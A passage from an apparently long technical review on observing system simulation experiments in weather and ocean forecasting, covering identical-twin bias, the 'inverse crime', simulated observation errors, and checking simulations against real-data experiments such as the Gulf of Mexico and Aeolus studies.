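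The dense network gained about one day outside the tropics and two to three days within them, less than a perfect model did. It began with the smallest errors in most of the atmosphere, 50 to 60 percent below the control outside the tropics. But the errors then grew very quickly, and within 24 hours they generally matched or exceeded those of the identical twins. When Privé and Errico repeated the test with the dense network and a GEOS-5 truth, this rapid growth did not occur, so they attribute it to model error. The dense observations had pulled GEOS-5 close to the ECMWF weather, and as soon as the observations stopped, GEOS-5 drifted back towards its own climate.

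With the realistic network, much of that preferred climate was already in the analysis. GEOS-5 was colder than the ECMWF truth in the deep tropics, and there were too few observations to correct this fully. As in the two-variable example, the model's own tendencies fill the gaps between observations, and the result is correct only if the truth has the same tendencies.

The choice of truth also reversed the conclusion about whether more accurate instruments would help. In the identical twin, observation errors reduced lead time by about 12 hours, and the loss persisted through all five days of the forecast. With the ECMWF truth, removing those errors improved the forecast very little after the first 24 hours. A planner who trusted the identical twin would pay for more precise instruments and get almost no lasting improvement.

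Privé and Errico include a simple equation for forecast error that helps to explain this. Let x be the error, λ the rate at which existing error grows, and f the rate at which the model adds new error:

dx/dt = λx + f

If f is constant, the error after a time t is

x(t) = e^(λt) x(0) + (f/λ)(e^(λt) − 1)

The first term comes from the starting state and the second from the model. In an identical-twin experiment, f is zero, so the first term is the whole error and any improvement in the starting state carries through the entire forecast.

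Suppose existing error doubles every two and a half days, which is close to what Privé and Errico measured outside the tropics, and better instruments reduce the starting error from 1 to 0.8. If the model adds no error (f = 0), the forecast takes 19 hours longer to reach any given level of error. If the model adds error at a rate of 1 unit per day, the same instruments gain only about 4 hours. The equation shows why model error hides the benefit of a better start, but it is too simple to describe the actual forecasts, and Privé and Errico got a poor fit when they tried to estimate model error with it.

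A second cause probably contributed to the 12 hours. The assimilation system used the same error covariances in both settings, although the identical twin's background was much more accurate than those covariances implied. The system therefore gave the observations too much weight in the identical twin. Suppose it assumes an error variance of 1 for both the background and the observations, but the background's true error variance is 0.1. It uses a gain of 0.5, and the analysis has an error variance of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.275, compared with 0.1 for the background alone. Something like this happened in the twin control, where assimilation made the winds in the middle and lower atmosphere less accurate. So even an identical twin can make observations seem less useful than they are if researchers tuned the method for a less accurate model.

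Privé and Errico mention two further limits. They accidentally used observing networks from different years, 2005 and 2011, in the two settings, but they don't expect this to have affected the results much. More importantly, their "model error" is the difference between GEOS-5 and an ECMWF model from about 2005. The difference between GEOS-5 and the real atmosphere could be larger or smaller than that.

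Even so, the weather and ocean studies found that a shared model changes the relative value of the options as well as raising their scores. In the Gulf, it changed how satellites compared with profiles, and in the atmosphere, how precise instruments compared with better models. An identical-twin experiment can't test the second comparison, because its model has no faults to fix. So even researchers who know their scores are too high can't assume that the best option in the simulation is the best one in reality.

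### The inverse crime

Mathematicians who work on inverse problems call this mistake an inverse crime, a term that Kaipio and Somersalo (2005), in *Statistical and Computational Inverse Problems*, credit to a talk by Rainer Kress. In their account, researchers commit the crime in practice when they simulate data with the same model and the same discretisation (the division of space or time into cells) that they use to invert the data. The more general error underlying both conditions is treating the computational model as exact.

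Inverse problems are prone to this because many of them greatly magnify small discrepancies. In one of Kaipio and Somersalo's examples, the ends of a rod stay at zero degrees, and the task is to work out the rod's original temperatures from its temperatures some time later. Heat flow smooths out fine patterns much faster than coarse ones. By their formula, a pattern with N half-waves along a rod of length 1 shrinks to e^(−(Nπ)²T) of its original size after time T. For N = 3 and T = 0.1, that is about one part in 7,200.

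To recover the original pattern, a program has to multiply by 7,200, so a discrepancy of a thousandth of a degree in that pattern in the data makes the answer wrong by 7 degrees. But if researchers simulate the later temperatures with the same formula, the simulation divides the pattern by 7,200, the program multiplies it by 7,200, and the recovered temperatures are perfect.

The textbook chapter *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* demonstrates the effect on a blurred signal. The blur is a matrix that acts on 64 points, and the naive way to undo it is to apply the matrix's inverse. If the same matrix produced the blurred data, the reconstruction looks perfect. The chapter then simulates new data with a blur half-width of 0.041 instead of 0.04, calculating the blurred signal at 1,000 points and interpolating to the original 64. The naive method fails on these data even without added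 noise.

Practical methods use regularisation, which means they accept a slightly inaccurate reconstruction in exchange for stability. In the first test, they would rank below naive inversion, which gets a perfect score. A researcher who relied on that ranking would choose the method that is useless on real data.

The inverse crime and the identical twin overlap only partly. In an inverse problem, the "model" includes every step from the unknown to the measurement, so the observation formula H is part of it. A nonidentical twin experiment that uses the same H to simulate the observations and to assimilate them is therefore still partly an inverse crime.

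*Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), which is about reconstructing asteroids' shapes, argues that a new grid is not enough to avoid the problem, though Kaipio and Somersalo's two conditions could also suggest that it is. Tests that share a model give overconfident solutions and exaggerate how much detail a method can recover. To avoid this, researchers should also vary how they represent the asteroid's surface, use a different model of how it scatters light, with some random variation, and include noise that doesn't follow the usual bell curve.

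#### What a test with a shared model is good for

Researchers disagree about whether the inverse crime is always a mistake. In a textbook, David Colton and Rainer Kress warned that it leads to "trivial inversion" and said that the program that simulates the data should have "no connection" to the one that inverts them. Wirgin (2004) argues in *The inverse crime* that such inversions are not always trivial. If a measurement depends on both an unknown and its square, two different values of the unknown can produce the same measurement, and inverting with the correct model gives both.

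Wirgin's physical example is a flat mirror that reflects a wave. Moving the mirror by half a wavelength leaves the reflection unchanged, so one measurement fits infinitely many positions, even with a perfect model. A second measurement at another frequency can identify the right one. A test that uses the same model to generate and interpret the data can therefore show that the data are insufficient and suggest which further data would help.

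Wirgin's other argument is less convincing. He shows that if the data come from a quadratic formula and the inversion uses a linear one, the answer contains an error that grows with the difference between the formulas. He concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer shouldn't use unconnected models. But a simulation is meant to predict how a method will perform on real data. Wirgin acknowledges that nobody knows the formula that produced real data, so the test ought to reveal the error he wants to avoid.

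*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* gives tests with a shared model a limited role in electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of a body from voltages at electrodes on its surface. The natural first test is to simulate noise-free data with the model the reconstruction program uses and see whether the program recovers the right answer. If it fails, the program probably has a fault, unless the test case violates its built-in assumptions. If it passes, researchers should then simulate data with an independent model, or at least on a much finer grid that is not simply a subdivision of the old one.

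#### Why extra noise is not enough

Adding more random noise to the simulated data is a poor way to make up for a shared model, as Somersalo explains in *Inverse Crimes, Model Discrepancy and Statistical Error Modeling*. He computes the difference between the voltages that a fine and a coarse grid predict for the same impedance problem. The differences don't average to zero, and they are strongly correlated across the measurements. With good instruments, they are also larger than the measurement noise.

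The two-variable ocean has a simple version of this structure. The model error there is −0.4s, so it depends entirely on the surface error. A cautious user could raise the assumed error variance at depth from 0.1 to 0.26. The method would then give the float more weight, and the final variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.07. A user who knew how the error depends on s could reduce it to 0.05.

Somersalo's solution is to draw many possible bodies at random, 2,500 in one example, and compute the voltages for each on both grids. The average and covariance of the differences then become part of the error that the method expects. Kaipio and Somersalo, in *Statistical inverse problems*, likewise estimate the discretisation error and include it. This works if researchers have a better model to compare with, but it doesn't help with faults that both models share.

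#### Learned methods and the order of the results

Neural networks have made it harder to say what counts as an inverse crime. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) uses the same program to simulate X-ray measurements for training and testing, but denies that this is an inverse crime. Its reason is that the reconstruction method never uses the program itself, only pairs of images and measurements that the program produced. The paper adds that in real applications, training and test data may well come from the same measuring device.

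That defence is sound if the training data come from the device. If they come from a simulator, the method learns the simulator's behaviour, and a test on more simulated data can't reveal where the simulator is wrong. A weather model trained and tested on one reanalysis has the same problem.

*AdjointFlow* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which covers a learned method whose training and test data come from the same model. The paper trains a method to reconstruct objects from scattered waves, using data from an eighth-order numerical scheme, and tests it on data from less accurate fourth- and sixth-order schemes. Performance barely changes, except on one of the three sets of test images with the fourth-order scheme. A similar test on seismic imaging also finds a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on the details of one scheme. But all the schemes approximate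 the same wave equation, so the test doesn't measure how well the method works if the equation itself is wrong.

Another defence accepts that the scores are too high but holds that they still rank the methods correctly. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) compares several loss functions, the measures of error that a network's training tries to reduce. The paper concedes that it arguably commits the inverse crime by Colton and Kress's definition, because the same process generates all its training and test images. It argues that a different process might lower the quality of the results but should leave the relationship between the loss functions unchanged. The researchers found this when they varied the width of the blur used to make the test images.

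The defence is plausible in that case because the networks differed only in their loss function, and none had an obvious advantage from built-in information about how the images were made. It fails for the satellite and the float, because only the satellite's value at depth depends on the assumed link, and for naive and regularised deblurring, because only the naive method needs the matrix to be exactly right. A ranking is likely to stay the same under a different truth if all the candidates depend about equally on the shared assumption. Sparse autoencoder designs often make different assumptions about the features, such as how many are present at once, so a ranking on synthetic activations may partly reflect which design's assumptions best match the generator.

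## Making the simulated world and its observations realistic

The most direct remedy for these distortions is to build a better test, in which the simulated world resembles nature more closely and shares less with the forecast model. Hoffman and Atlas set five requirements for an OSSE whose numbers planners can rely on:

1. A state-of-the-art model generates the nature run. Simulated instruments can measure only the weather that this model produces. If its storms vary too little, for example, the analysis will look too accurate because there is less to get wrong.
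2. The nature run's model differs realistically from the forecast model. Otherwise a few observations bring the analysis so close to the truth that a new instrument has little left to improve.
3. The assimilation system follows current or future practice, because an instrument's value depends on how forecasters use its data. The AIRS infrared sounder measures 2,378 channels (narrow bands of wavelength), but the US system used only 145 of them when Hoffman and Atlas wrote.
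4. The simulated observations have realistic coverage and errors. Instruments that see through clouds or never drift would look better than any real instrument.
5. The complete system reproduces the accuracy of real forecasts and the measured value of existing instruments, since each part can look reasonable while the combination does not.

The first two requirements can conflict, because the best available model may be the one that the forecasters already use.

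In *The OSSE checklist*, Hoffman and Atlas turn the requirements into questions for people who run OSSEs or use their results. They mark most unsatisfactory answers with a "caution", but they mark using a reanalysis as the truth with a "danger". Where a reanalysis had no observations to draw on, it is little more than a short forecast. A simulated instrument that samples those places therefore measures roughly what the background already contains, and seems to add nothing. The warning concerns new instruments, so it applies only partly to the experiments that tested learned weather models against ERA5.

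### A simulated planet

NASA's G5NR illustrates what the first requirement involves. *A 7-km Non-Hydrostatic Global Mesoscale Simulation for OSSEs* (Putman, Darmenov and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a two-year global simulation by the GEOS-5 model, made to supply synthetic observations to NASA, NOAA and others. According to Hoffman and Atlas, the model projects the Earth onto the six faces of a cube. Each face has 1,440 by 1,440 grid points and 72 layers of air, for a total of almost 900 million volumes, each about 7 km across. The simulation took just over 75 days of dedicated computing. Its output, saved every half hour of simulated time, fills nearly four petabytes, or four million gigabytes.

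The G5NR covers May 2005 to June 2007, but its weather differs from the real weather of those years. On 11 September 2006, for example, it has one major hurricane coming ashore on the US Gulf Coast and another south of Baja California. A nature run starts from an analysis of the real atmosphere but receives no atmospheric observations after that, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, the simulated weather diverges from the real weather within a few weeks. Masutani and colleagues consider this divergence harmless if the statistics of the simulated weather match those of the real atmosphere.

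The checklist suggests testing this by collecting some statistic for each of the past several years, replacing one year at random with a year from the nature run, and seeing whether the substituted year stands out. For example, a nature run whose cyclones all missed North America would fail this test.

The G5NR performed well on most measures in NASA's evaluation, but its clouds differ from real ones. Hoffman and Atlas conclude that a nature run "may be valid for some OSSEs, and not for others". Infrared sounders can't measure through thick cloud, so a nature run with too little cloud produces too many usable readings. If 30 out of 100 places have clear sky in reality but 40 do in the simulation, a simulated sounder produces a third more usable readings than a real one would.

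The same fault should matter much less for radio occultation, which infers temperature and humidity from the delay of navigation signals passing through the atmosphere. Clouds hardly affect those signals. But the fault could still distort the result indirectly, because the simulation also has to include the infrared sounders already in orbit. If the fault lets them collect too much data, the new instrument has less to add.

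Researchers can correct some faults before they simulate any observations. Masutani and colleagues describe an older ECMWF nature run with too little low cloud over the oceans and too much over snow, which the team adjusted. The run also seemed to have too much high cloud, but the real cloud records were too unreliable to confirm this. More fundamentally, the run lasted only a month, and its tropics drifted away from the real starting state for much of that time, so researchers could not use it to judge the effect of tropical data.

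A nature run's validity also depends on the model under test. The G5NR is a fraternal twin for NASA's standard GEOS-5, but NOAA's forecast model has substantially different physics. To check that the difference was large enough, NOAA's team started forecasts from G5NR states and compared their errors with those of real forecasts. The model predicted the simulated weather somewhat better than the real weather. Hoffman and Atlas judged the gap small enough to rule out a twin problem. This check may not be sufficient, because in the Gulf of Mexico study the identical twin exaggerated the benefit of satellite data even though its errors grew at realistic rates.

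A careful nature run doesn't help if the rest of the experiment can't be done. Privé (2023), in *OSSEs*, advises against running an OSSE when researchers can't model the phenomenon of interest, simulate the new observations or assimilate them.

### Where the simulated instruments look

The simplest way to place simulated observations is to copy the times and positions of real ones. This gives a realistic number of observations, but their positions reflect the real weather, not the simulated weather. Ships avoid storms, for example, so a ship that followed a safe route in reality may sail through a storm in the nature run. Likewise, a satellite reading that forecasters accepted because the real sky was clear may fall in a simulated cloud.

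Hoffman and Atlas consider the cloud problem tolerable for systems that ignore cloud-affected readings anyway. For later OSSEs, they recommend using each satellite's orbit to calculate where it takes readings, simulating the effect of any clouds on those readings, and letting the assimilation system's quality checks reject the bad ones.

NASA's system already does part of this. Errico, Privé and Carvalho explain in *The GMAO OSSE for Weather Analysis and Prediction* that its weather balloons drift with the simulated winds. The system also produces wind measurements from moving clouds only where the nature run has clouds that a satellite could distinguish.

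### What can be wrong with an observation

A value copied from the nature run has no error until researchers add one. Errico and colleagues therefore insist that OSSEs are "about simulating observation errors and other system errors", not just simulating observations. *The importance of simulated errors in observing system simulation experiments* (Privé, Errico and McCarty, 2021) lists instrument error, representativeness error and errors in the observation formula among the types of error in real data.

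Any of these errors can have a random part, which changes from reading to reading, and a systematic part, which recurs in similar conditions. Errors can also be correlated, so neighbouring readings tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Differences between simulated and real observation errors matter most when there are many observations. Suppose ten thermometers measure the same temperature, each with an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten readings has an error variance of 0.1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.55. And if all ten thermometers read half a degree too high, so does their average. A simulation that adds only independent random errors will therefore exaggerate the value of dense data, such as satellite observations.

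*Development, Validation, and Application of OSSEs at NASA/GMAO*, by Errico and Privé, describes a NASA system that adds errors to its simulated observations, including vertically correlated errors for balloon soundings and errors correlated between channels for infrared sounders. The system adds no systematic errors. Errico and Privé suggest that errors the assimilation effectively removes may not need careful simulation, and operational systems do estimate and correct biases in satellite readings. NOAA's older OSSE system added no errors to conventional observations, while the newer one includes both random errors and biases.

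#### Detail that the model cannot hold

Representativeness error is harder to simulate because it depends on the model as well as on the instrument. Masutani and colleagues define it with this equation:

y_t = H(x_t) + ε_r

Here x_t is the true atmosphere after smoothing to the model's grid, and y_t is the true value in the volume of air that the instrument samples. H is the observation formula, and ε_r is the representativeness error. A thermometer samples far less air than a grid cell contains, while some satellite readings average over more. Both mismatches contribute to ε_r, as do approximations in H.

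If the instrument and representativeness errors are uncorrelated, their covariances add up to R, the observation-error matrix in the gain formula.

In an OSSE, some of this error arises automatically when the nature run has finer cells than the forecast model. Even the nature run can't resolve gusts, turbulence and small clouds, so researchers have to add their effect as noise. Errico and Privé warn that the error that arises automatically is probably smaller than the real error.

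Experts disagreed about how much noise to add. In *Discussion on representativeness error for OSSEs* (2006), an email exchange that Ronald Errico started, Erik Andersson of ECMWF proposed adding the observed variation at scales too small for the nature run's grid. Ad Stoffelen, of the Dutch weather service, replied that models also lose variation at scales well above their grid spacing. In his experience with winds, this loss is usually larger than all the variation below the grid scale. If so, noise that covers only the smallest scales would leave the simulated observations too accurate.

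### Changing the observation formula

A simulation can also hide errors in the observation formula, as in the earlier example of the satellite that reads half a degree too high. Let N(x) be what a real instrument would read in the state x, apart from random noise. The assimilation system interprets the reading with its formula H, and researchers use a formula G to simulate the reading. The formula error is then

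- N(x) − H(x) in reality
- G(x) − H(x) in the simulation.

If G and H are the same, the simulated formula error is zero in every state. Using a different G makes it nonzero, but Hoffman and Atlas warn that this doesn't guarantee a realistic error. Suppose humid air raises the real readings by half a degree, and H leaves this effect out. A second laboratory's formula, used as G, might leave it out too, while giving values 0.1 degrees below H over snow. The simulated error would then have the wrong size and sign and occur in the wrong places.

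Errico and Privé point out in *Some General and Fundamental Requirements for Designing Observing System Simulation Experiments* that a better G can make the simulated observations harder to use. With real data, improving H brings it closer to N and the error shrinks. In an OSSE, researchers usually keep the forecasters' H and improve G, so the two formulas differ more and the error grows, which is an improvement if the error had been too small.

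As in Somersalo's impedance problem, random noise can't fully replace the missing error. Masutani and colleagues note that a fast radiation formula produces almost the same error whenever it is applied to the same atmospheric profile. These errors can look random across a large collection of profiles, but if a weather pattern persists for a week, the real error persists with it, while independent noise averages out.

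The checklist suggests simulating satellite readings with a different radiation program, or with the same program but altered coefficients, such as those that describe how gases absorb radiation. NASA has not always done this. In *Observing System Simulation Experiments and their Requirements*, Privé describes simulating the readings with a program called CRTM and remarks that a different formula "would be optimal". For instruments that don't exist yet, Privé advised in 2023 that researchers try a range of errors and formulas. That seems wise, because there are no real readings to show which is correct.

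### Tuning the errors to match real innovations

For existing instruments, real readings provide a target for the simulated ones. Forecasters can calculate an innovation, which is the observation minus the background forecast, without knowing the truth. It equals the observation error minus the background error, so if the two errors are independent, its variance is the sum of theirs.

Hoffman and Atlas describe how Errico, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Development and Validation of Observing System Simulation Experiments*, used this to choose the size of the random errors. They looked for an added error that satisfies

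real innovation variance = simulated innovation variance with perfect observations + variance of the added error

Suppose real innovations have a variance of 1.0, and a simulation with perfect observations gives 0.6. Researchers then add errors with a variance of 0.4 to the simulated observations. They have to run the simulation again, because the noisier observations worsen the analyses and, in turn, the backgrounds.

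A simple forecasting system shows the effect. It uses a gain of 0.5 in every round, so the analysis error variance is a quarter of the background error variance plus a quarter of the observation error variance. The next forecast carries this error forward unchanged and adds model error with a variance of 0.45. With perfect observations, the background error variance settles at 0.6, because 0.6/4 + 0.45 = 0.6. The table shows where each run settles if the researchers repeatedly correct the added error.

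| Run | Variance of added error | Background error variance | Innovation variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| Final value | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The first estimate of 0.40 was a third too high. Real systems need less correction. Errico and colleagues found that the procedure converged almost immediately for purely random errors. In a test with the G5NR, the differences between the simulated and real balloon innovations were not statistically significant after one adjustment. One likely reason is that a real background depends on many kinds of data, so changing the error of one kind affects it less than in this example.

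Small mistakes in the errors added to simulated observations can affect the comparison between instruments. Stoffelen recalled that in a study for a planned European wind satellite, his group had slightly underestimated the errors in balloon winds, which gave the balloons a relatively large influence.

Researchers could also tune the average error by matching the average innovation, but Hoffman and Atlas advise caution. If the background is half a degree colder than the readings on average, either the thermometers read too high or the model is too cold. The average innovation is the same in both cases, so matching it could attribute the model's bias to accurate thermometers.

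### Why noisy observations can't replace model error

The variance has the same ambiguity. In the 2007 email discussion that NOAA recorded, Andersson objected firmly to a suggestion in the minutes that researchers could adjust the observation error until a simulation matched reality. He wrote that observation error enters only where instruments measure, while model error arises everywhere, especially where physical processes such as cloud formation are active. Simple tuning therefore can't substitute one for the other.

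The forecasting system in the table shows what would go wrong. Suppose its final values are correct for the real atmosphere, so the observations have an error variance of 0.3 and the model adds 0.45 in every round. Researchers build a simulation whose truth comes from a model too similar to the one under test, so the forecast adds model error of only 0.15. They tune the observation error until the innovation variance is 1.0.

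| | Real system | Simulation with too little model error |
|---|---|---|
| Model error added per round | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Observation error | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Background error | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Innovation variance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Analysis error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reduction from background to analysis | 64% | 38% |

The simulated innovations match the real ones exactly, but the simulated observations have twice the real error variance, and the simulated background has little more than half the real background error variance. The observations therefore appear much less useful than they are. Over four rounds, the real model adds 1.8 to the error variance at a place without instruments, while the simulated model adds 0.6. Extra observation noise could affect the error there only through corrections based on distant instruments, and its effect would not have the pattern of the missing model error.

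Andersson expected that leaving out model error would always make observations look less useful, as it does here. The Gulf study found that it made satellite data look more useful, because the identical twin also gave the method correct links between the surface and the deep water. An experimenter therefore can't assume the direction of the bias and correct for it afterwards.

Privé, McGrath-Spangler and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Observing System Simulation Experiments*, still call the shortage of model error a common problem that affects both forecast skill and the apparent value of observations. To add more error, researchers have to change one of the models. Hoffman and Atlas suggest altering the formulas for small-scale processes in either the forecast model or the model behind the nature run. However, the checklist specifies the forecast model that forecasters actually use,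 so results from an altered version may not apply to them. Altering the nature run's model instead could make the simulated weather less realistic.

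## Checking a simulation against experiments with real data

A simulation with a realistic nature run and well-tuned errors can still be wrong about how much an instrument improves forecasts. Researchers can check this with an existing instrument. They run an OSE to measure how much real forecasts deteriorate without its data, then withhold the same data in the simulation. If the forecasts deteriorate by similar amounts, researchers have some reason to trust the simulation's predictions for an instrument that nobody has built yet.

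### Withholding the same instrument twice

The comparison takes four runs, with and without the instrument in each system. The instrument's impact is

impact = error without the instrument − error with it

In the real system, researchers have to measure error against an imperfect reference, such as independent observations or the best available analysis. For a fair comparison, they should use the same kind of reference in the simulation, even though they know the true state there.

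In *Validation and Calibration of an Observing Systems Simulation Experiment (OSSE) System*, Ide, Boukabara and colleagues (2019) tested a simulation system built on NASA's G5NR against experiments with real data. They withheld data from polar-orbiting satellites, leaving three satellites and then two, and ran week-long forecasts every day from 7 July to 7 August 2014. In both the real and simulated systems, they scored the forecasts against analyses that used the full network.

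This gave them more than 100,000 scores per system, for different variables, heights, regions and lead times. They converted each score to a rank between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) and averaged the ranks. Losing satellites lowered the average by similar amounts in reality and in the simulation. Using ranks let them combine wind and temperature scores, but ranks discard the size of the errors. If every simulated error doubled, the simulated loss would double too, but the ranks would stay the same. Some individual scores agreed less well than the average did. For one standard measure of large-scale weather patterns in the northern hemisphere, the simulated loss was not statistically significant.

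### Repairing or rescaling the simulation

If the real and simulated impacts differ, researchers can change the simulation or correct its results afterwards. Atlas, Bucci and colleagues describe both options in *Observing System Simulation Experiments to Assess the Potential Impact*. The correction uses a constant of proportionality, which is the real impact of an existing instrument divided by its simulated impact:

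corrected impact of new instrument = simulated impact of new instrument × (real impact of existing instrument / simulated impact of existing instrument)

Suppose that withholding weather balloons raises the forecast error by 4 percent in reality and by 5 percent in the simulation. The constant is the ratio of the real effect to the simulated one, 4/5 = 0.8. If a proposed wind satellite reduces the simulated error by 10 percent, the corrected estimate is 0.8 × 10 = 8 percent.

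This assumes that the simulation exaggerates the satellite's value as much as the balloons'. That is reasonable if the two instruments measure similar things in similar places, but it can fail badly otherwise. In the earlier two-temperature ocean, the satellite's reduction was 43 percent in reality and 91 percent in the simulation, so the constant is about 0.47. Applying that constant to the float would lower its simulated contribution from 4.5 points to about 2, even further from the real figure of 37.

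Repairing the simulation addresses the cause of the disagreement, but it also has limits. In the slides *Observing System Simulation Experiments for Fun and Profit*, Privé (2015) reports that changes to the simulated observations can hardly alter forecast errors beyond about 24 hours, because model error dominates after that. Also, if researchers adjust a simulation until it gives the right impact for balloons, they can no longer use balloons to test it and need to withhold a different instrument.

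### Criteria for ocean twins

Oceanographers took over this procedure from weather science. Halliwell, Srinivasan and colleagues (2014), in *Rigorous Evaluation of a Fraternal Twin Ocean OSSE System*, set out what an ocean twin should satisfy:

1. The simulated ocean reproduces the phenomena that the instruments measure. It can have other faults if researchers leave the affected areas and variables out of the evaluation.
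2. The truth model and the tested model differ substantially in physics, resolution and boundary conditions.
3. The two models drift apart about as fast as a state-of-the-art model drifts from the real ocean, and the differences have similar properties.
4. Withholding an instrument has the same effect in the simulation as in reality.

They applied these criteria to their own system for the Gulf of Mexico, which used two configurations of HYCOM with different vertical grids and mixing formulas. The configuration that served as the truth had cells about 4 km wide, compared with 8 km for the tested model. Both models made the water over the west Florida shelf much too salty, so the team evaluated only the open Gulf. They did not deliberately introduce differences in the winds or boundary conditions.

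They could not check the third criterion directly, because measuring how fast a model drifts from the real ocean requires starting it from a perfect copy of that ocean. Instead, they compared the typical size of the differences in sea surface height over six years. The two models differed from each other about as much as each differed from satellite maps.

For the fourth criterion, they used data from 2010. On nine days that year, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a research aircraft dropped temperature, salinity and current probes into the Gulf. They first withheld the aircraft's temperature and salinity profiles, then also withheld two of the three altimeters, satellite radars that measure the height of the sea surface. The table shows how much each step changed the average error.

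| Data withheld | Variable scored | Change in real error | Change in simulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft profiles | Temperature, top 250 m | +51% | +58% |
| Aircraft profiles | Depth of the 20-degree layer | +35% | +43% |
| Aircraft profiles | East–west current | −11% | −3% |
| Aircraft profiles | North–south current | −10% | −3% |
| Two altimeters as well | Temperature, top 250 m | +17% | +14% |
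| Two altimeters as well | Depth of the 20-degree layer | +31% | +38% |
| Two altimeters as well | East–west current | +15% | +18% |
| Two altimeters as well | North–south current | +24% | +8% |

Halliwell and colleagues judged the results similar enough to use the system without a correction. In their 2012 outline, they had committed to deriving one if the conclusions differed, but gave no figure for how much disagreement they would accept. The agreement is close for temperature and much looser for currents. No single constant would fix the differences, because the aircraft's effect on temperature would need a constant of 0.88 and the altimeters' effect on the north–south current would need 3.

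The close match for temperature is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers scored temperature against the aircraft profiles, which the complete run had already assimilated. Part of the 51 percent, and of the simulated 58 percent, therefore measures how well the run fits its own data. The measurements of currents are a better test because no run assimilated them. Withholding the aircraft data slightly reduced the errors against these measurements in both systems. The team found the same surprising effect in a US Navy system, so their own assimilation software probably did not cause it.

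Drifting buoys gave another independent check. The researchers released simulated drifters where real ones had been and scored how closely the paths matched over 40 hours, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no skill. The two extra altimeters raised the score from 0.26 to 0.35 in reality and from 0.24 to 0.31 in the simulation. This is good evidence that the system estimates the value of altimeters about correctly. There is less evidence that it does so for the aircraft, because the Gulf's large currents change slowly and the nine flights provide only about eight independent samples of the temperature field.

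Halliwell, Kourafalou and colleagues (2015) later built a similar system for the North Atlantic. It overestimated impacts by less than 10 percent on average, so its results need only a small correction.

#### Why error growth is not enough

The fourth criterion matters because a simulation can meet the third and still be misleading, as the identical-twin experiment was in the Gulf study by Yu and colleagues.

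In the example with two temperatures, the surface error has the same variance in the identical twin as in the real ocean, so a researcher who compared only surface errors would find a perfect match and miss the faulty link to the deep water. Withholding the satellite data would expose the fault if the researcher had measurements at depth to score against.

### Mixing real and simulated observations

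Some researchers keep the real observations and simulate only the new instrument, so the existing data retain their real errors and gaps. But it is hard to find a truth from which to simulate the new readings. Readings from a nature run would contradict the real ones, because its storms are in different places.

Tan, Andersson and colleagues (2007) worked around this problem in *Observing system impact assessment using a data assimilation ensemble technique*. They wanted to predict the value of Aeolus, a planned European satellite that would measure winds with a laser. They simulated its winds from short-range forecasts by the UK Met Office, which follow the real weather closely, and assimilated them with ECMWF's system. Using another centre's forecasts kept the simulated winds from agreeing too well with ECMWF's model.

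They ran four assimilations in parallel and added different random errors to the observations in each. The spread between the four indicates how uncertain the analysis is, so a useful instrument should reduce it. Comparison with real innovations showed that the spread was only about half as large as the actual forecast error, so they doubled it:

impact = 2 × (spread without the instrument − spread with it)

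To test the method, they withheld data from weather balloons and ground-based wind profilers and compared the result with an ordinary OSE for the same period. The two results agreed over most continents but matched poorly over Brazil, South Africa and Alaska, partly because four runs give a noisy estimate. The method predicted that Aeolus would have a similar impact to the balloons and profilers outside the tropics and a larger one in the tropics. The doubling affects both estimates equally, so it doesn't change this ranking.

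Tan and colleagues argue that their design avoids the identical-twin problem because it never compares the result with a simulated truth. But all four runs use the same forecast model, so they share its faults. In the two-temperature ocean, such runs would all apply the wrong link between the layers, and their spread would shrink as if the link were right. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses any bias that affects every run. Marseille, Stoffelen and Barkmeijer (2008) add that the method relies on error covariances that researchers generally don't know.

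Their alternative, in *Sensitivity Observing System Experiment (SOSE)*, starts from a real forecast that went wrong. They calculate which small changes to the starting state would have improved the forecast most, keep the changes consistent with the existing observations, and treat the corrected state as the truth when they simulate the new instrument. In a shorter account, Stoffelen, Marseille and Barkmeijer point out that this lets them study real storms that forecasters missed, which an OSSE can't do. But a change to the starting state may improve the forecast by compensating for a fault in the model, and the new instrument would then appear useful for measuring something that was never in the atmosphere.

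### Predictions that researchers could check after launch

The most direct check on a prediction about a new instrument is to launch it and run an OSE with its data.

Atlas and colleagues report that real data confirmed several predictions from OSSEs. Before launch, OSSEs had predicted the relative impact of two scatterometers, radars that infer wind from the roughness of the sea surface. One flew on the European ERS satellites and the other was NASA's NSCAT. Other OSSEs had predicted the impact of the AIRS infrared sounder and the importance of removing the effect of clouds from its readings.

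They give no figures, so readers can't tell how close the predictions were. If the prediction for the scatterometers was only that one would help more than the other, a guess would have had an even chance of being right. The cases are also a selection, since Robert Atlas worked on OSSEs for decades and researchers have more reason to recall a prediction that came true than one that failed. Nobody can calculate a success rate without also counting the failures, and there were some. Halliwell and colleagues write that early atmospheric OSSEs often overestimated or underestimated an instrument's impact, and that nobody noticed until the instrument was in use.

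#### The case of Aeolus

Aeolus is a better test because researchers published detailed predictions long before its launch in 2018. Stoffelen, Marseille and colleagues (2006) ran a full OSSE in *ADM-Aeolus Doppler wind lidar Observing System Simulation Experiment*. They used a 30-day run of ECMWF's model from the early 1990s as the truth and tested the satellite with ECMWF's 1999 model. In the northern hemisphere, the simulated Aeolus data extended five-day wind forecasts by about 0.25 days at a height of roughly 5.5 km and by 0.4 days at roughly 12 km. The data improved 14 of 15 forecasts, but these started on consecutive days, so they were not fully independent. Atlas and colleagues recommend leaving a few days between forecasts for this reason.

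Stoffelen and colleagues checked their simulation by comparing its innovations with those of the real 1999 system. This was a weaker test than withholding an existing instrument would have been, because innovations can match for the wrong reasons. The innovations matched only approximately. Typical values for balloon winds were 3.2 metres per second in the simulation and 3.7 in reality, and for aircraft winds 5.8 and 4.3.

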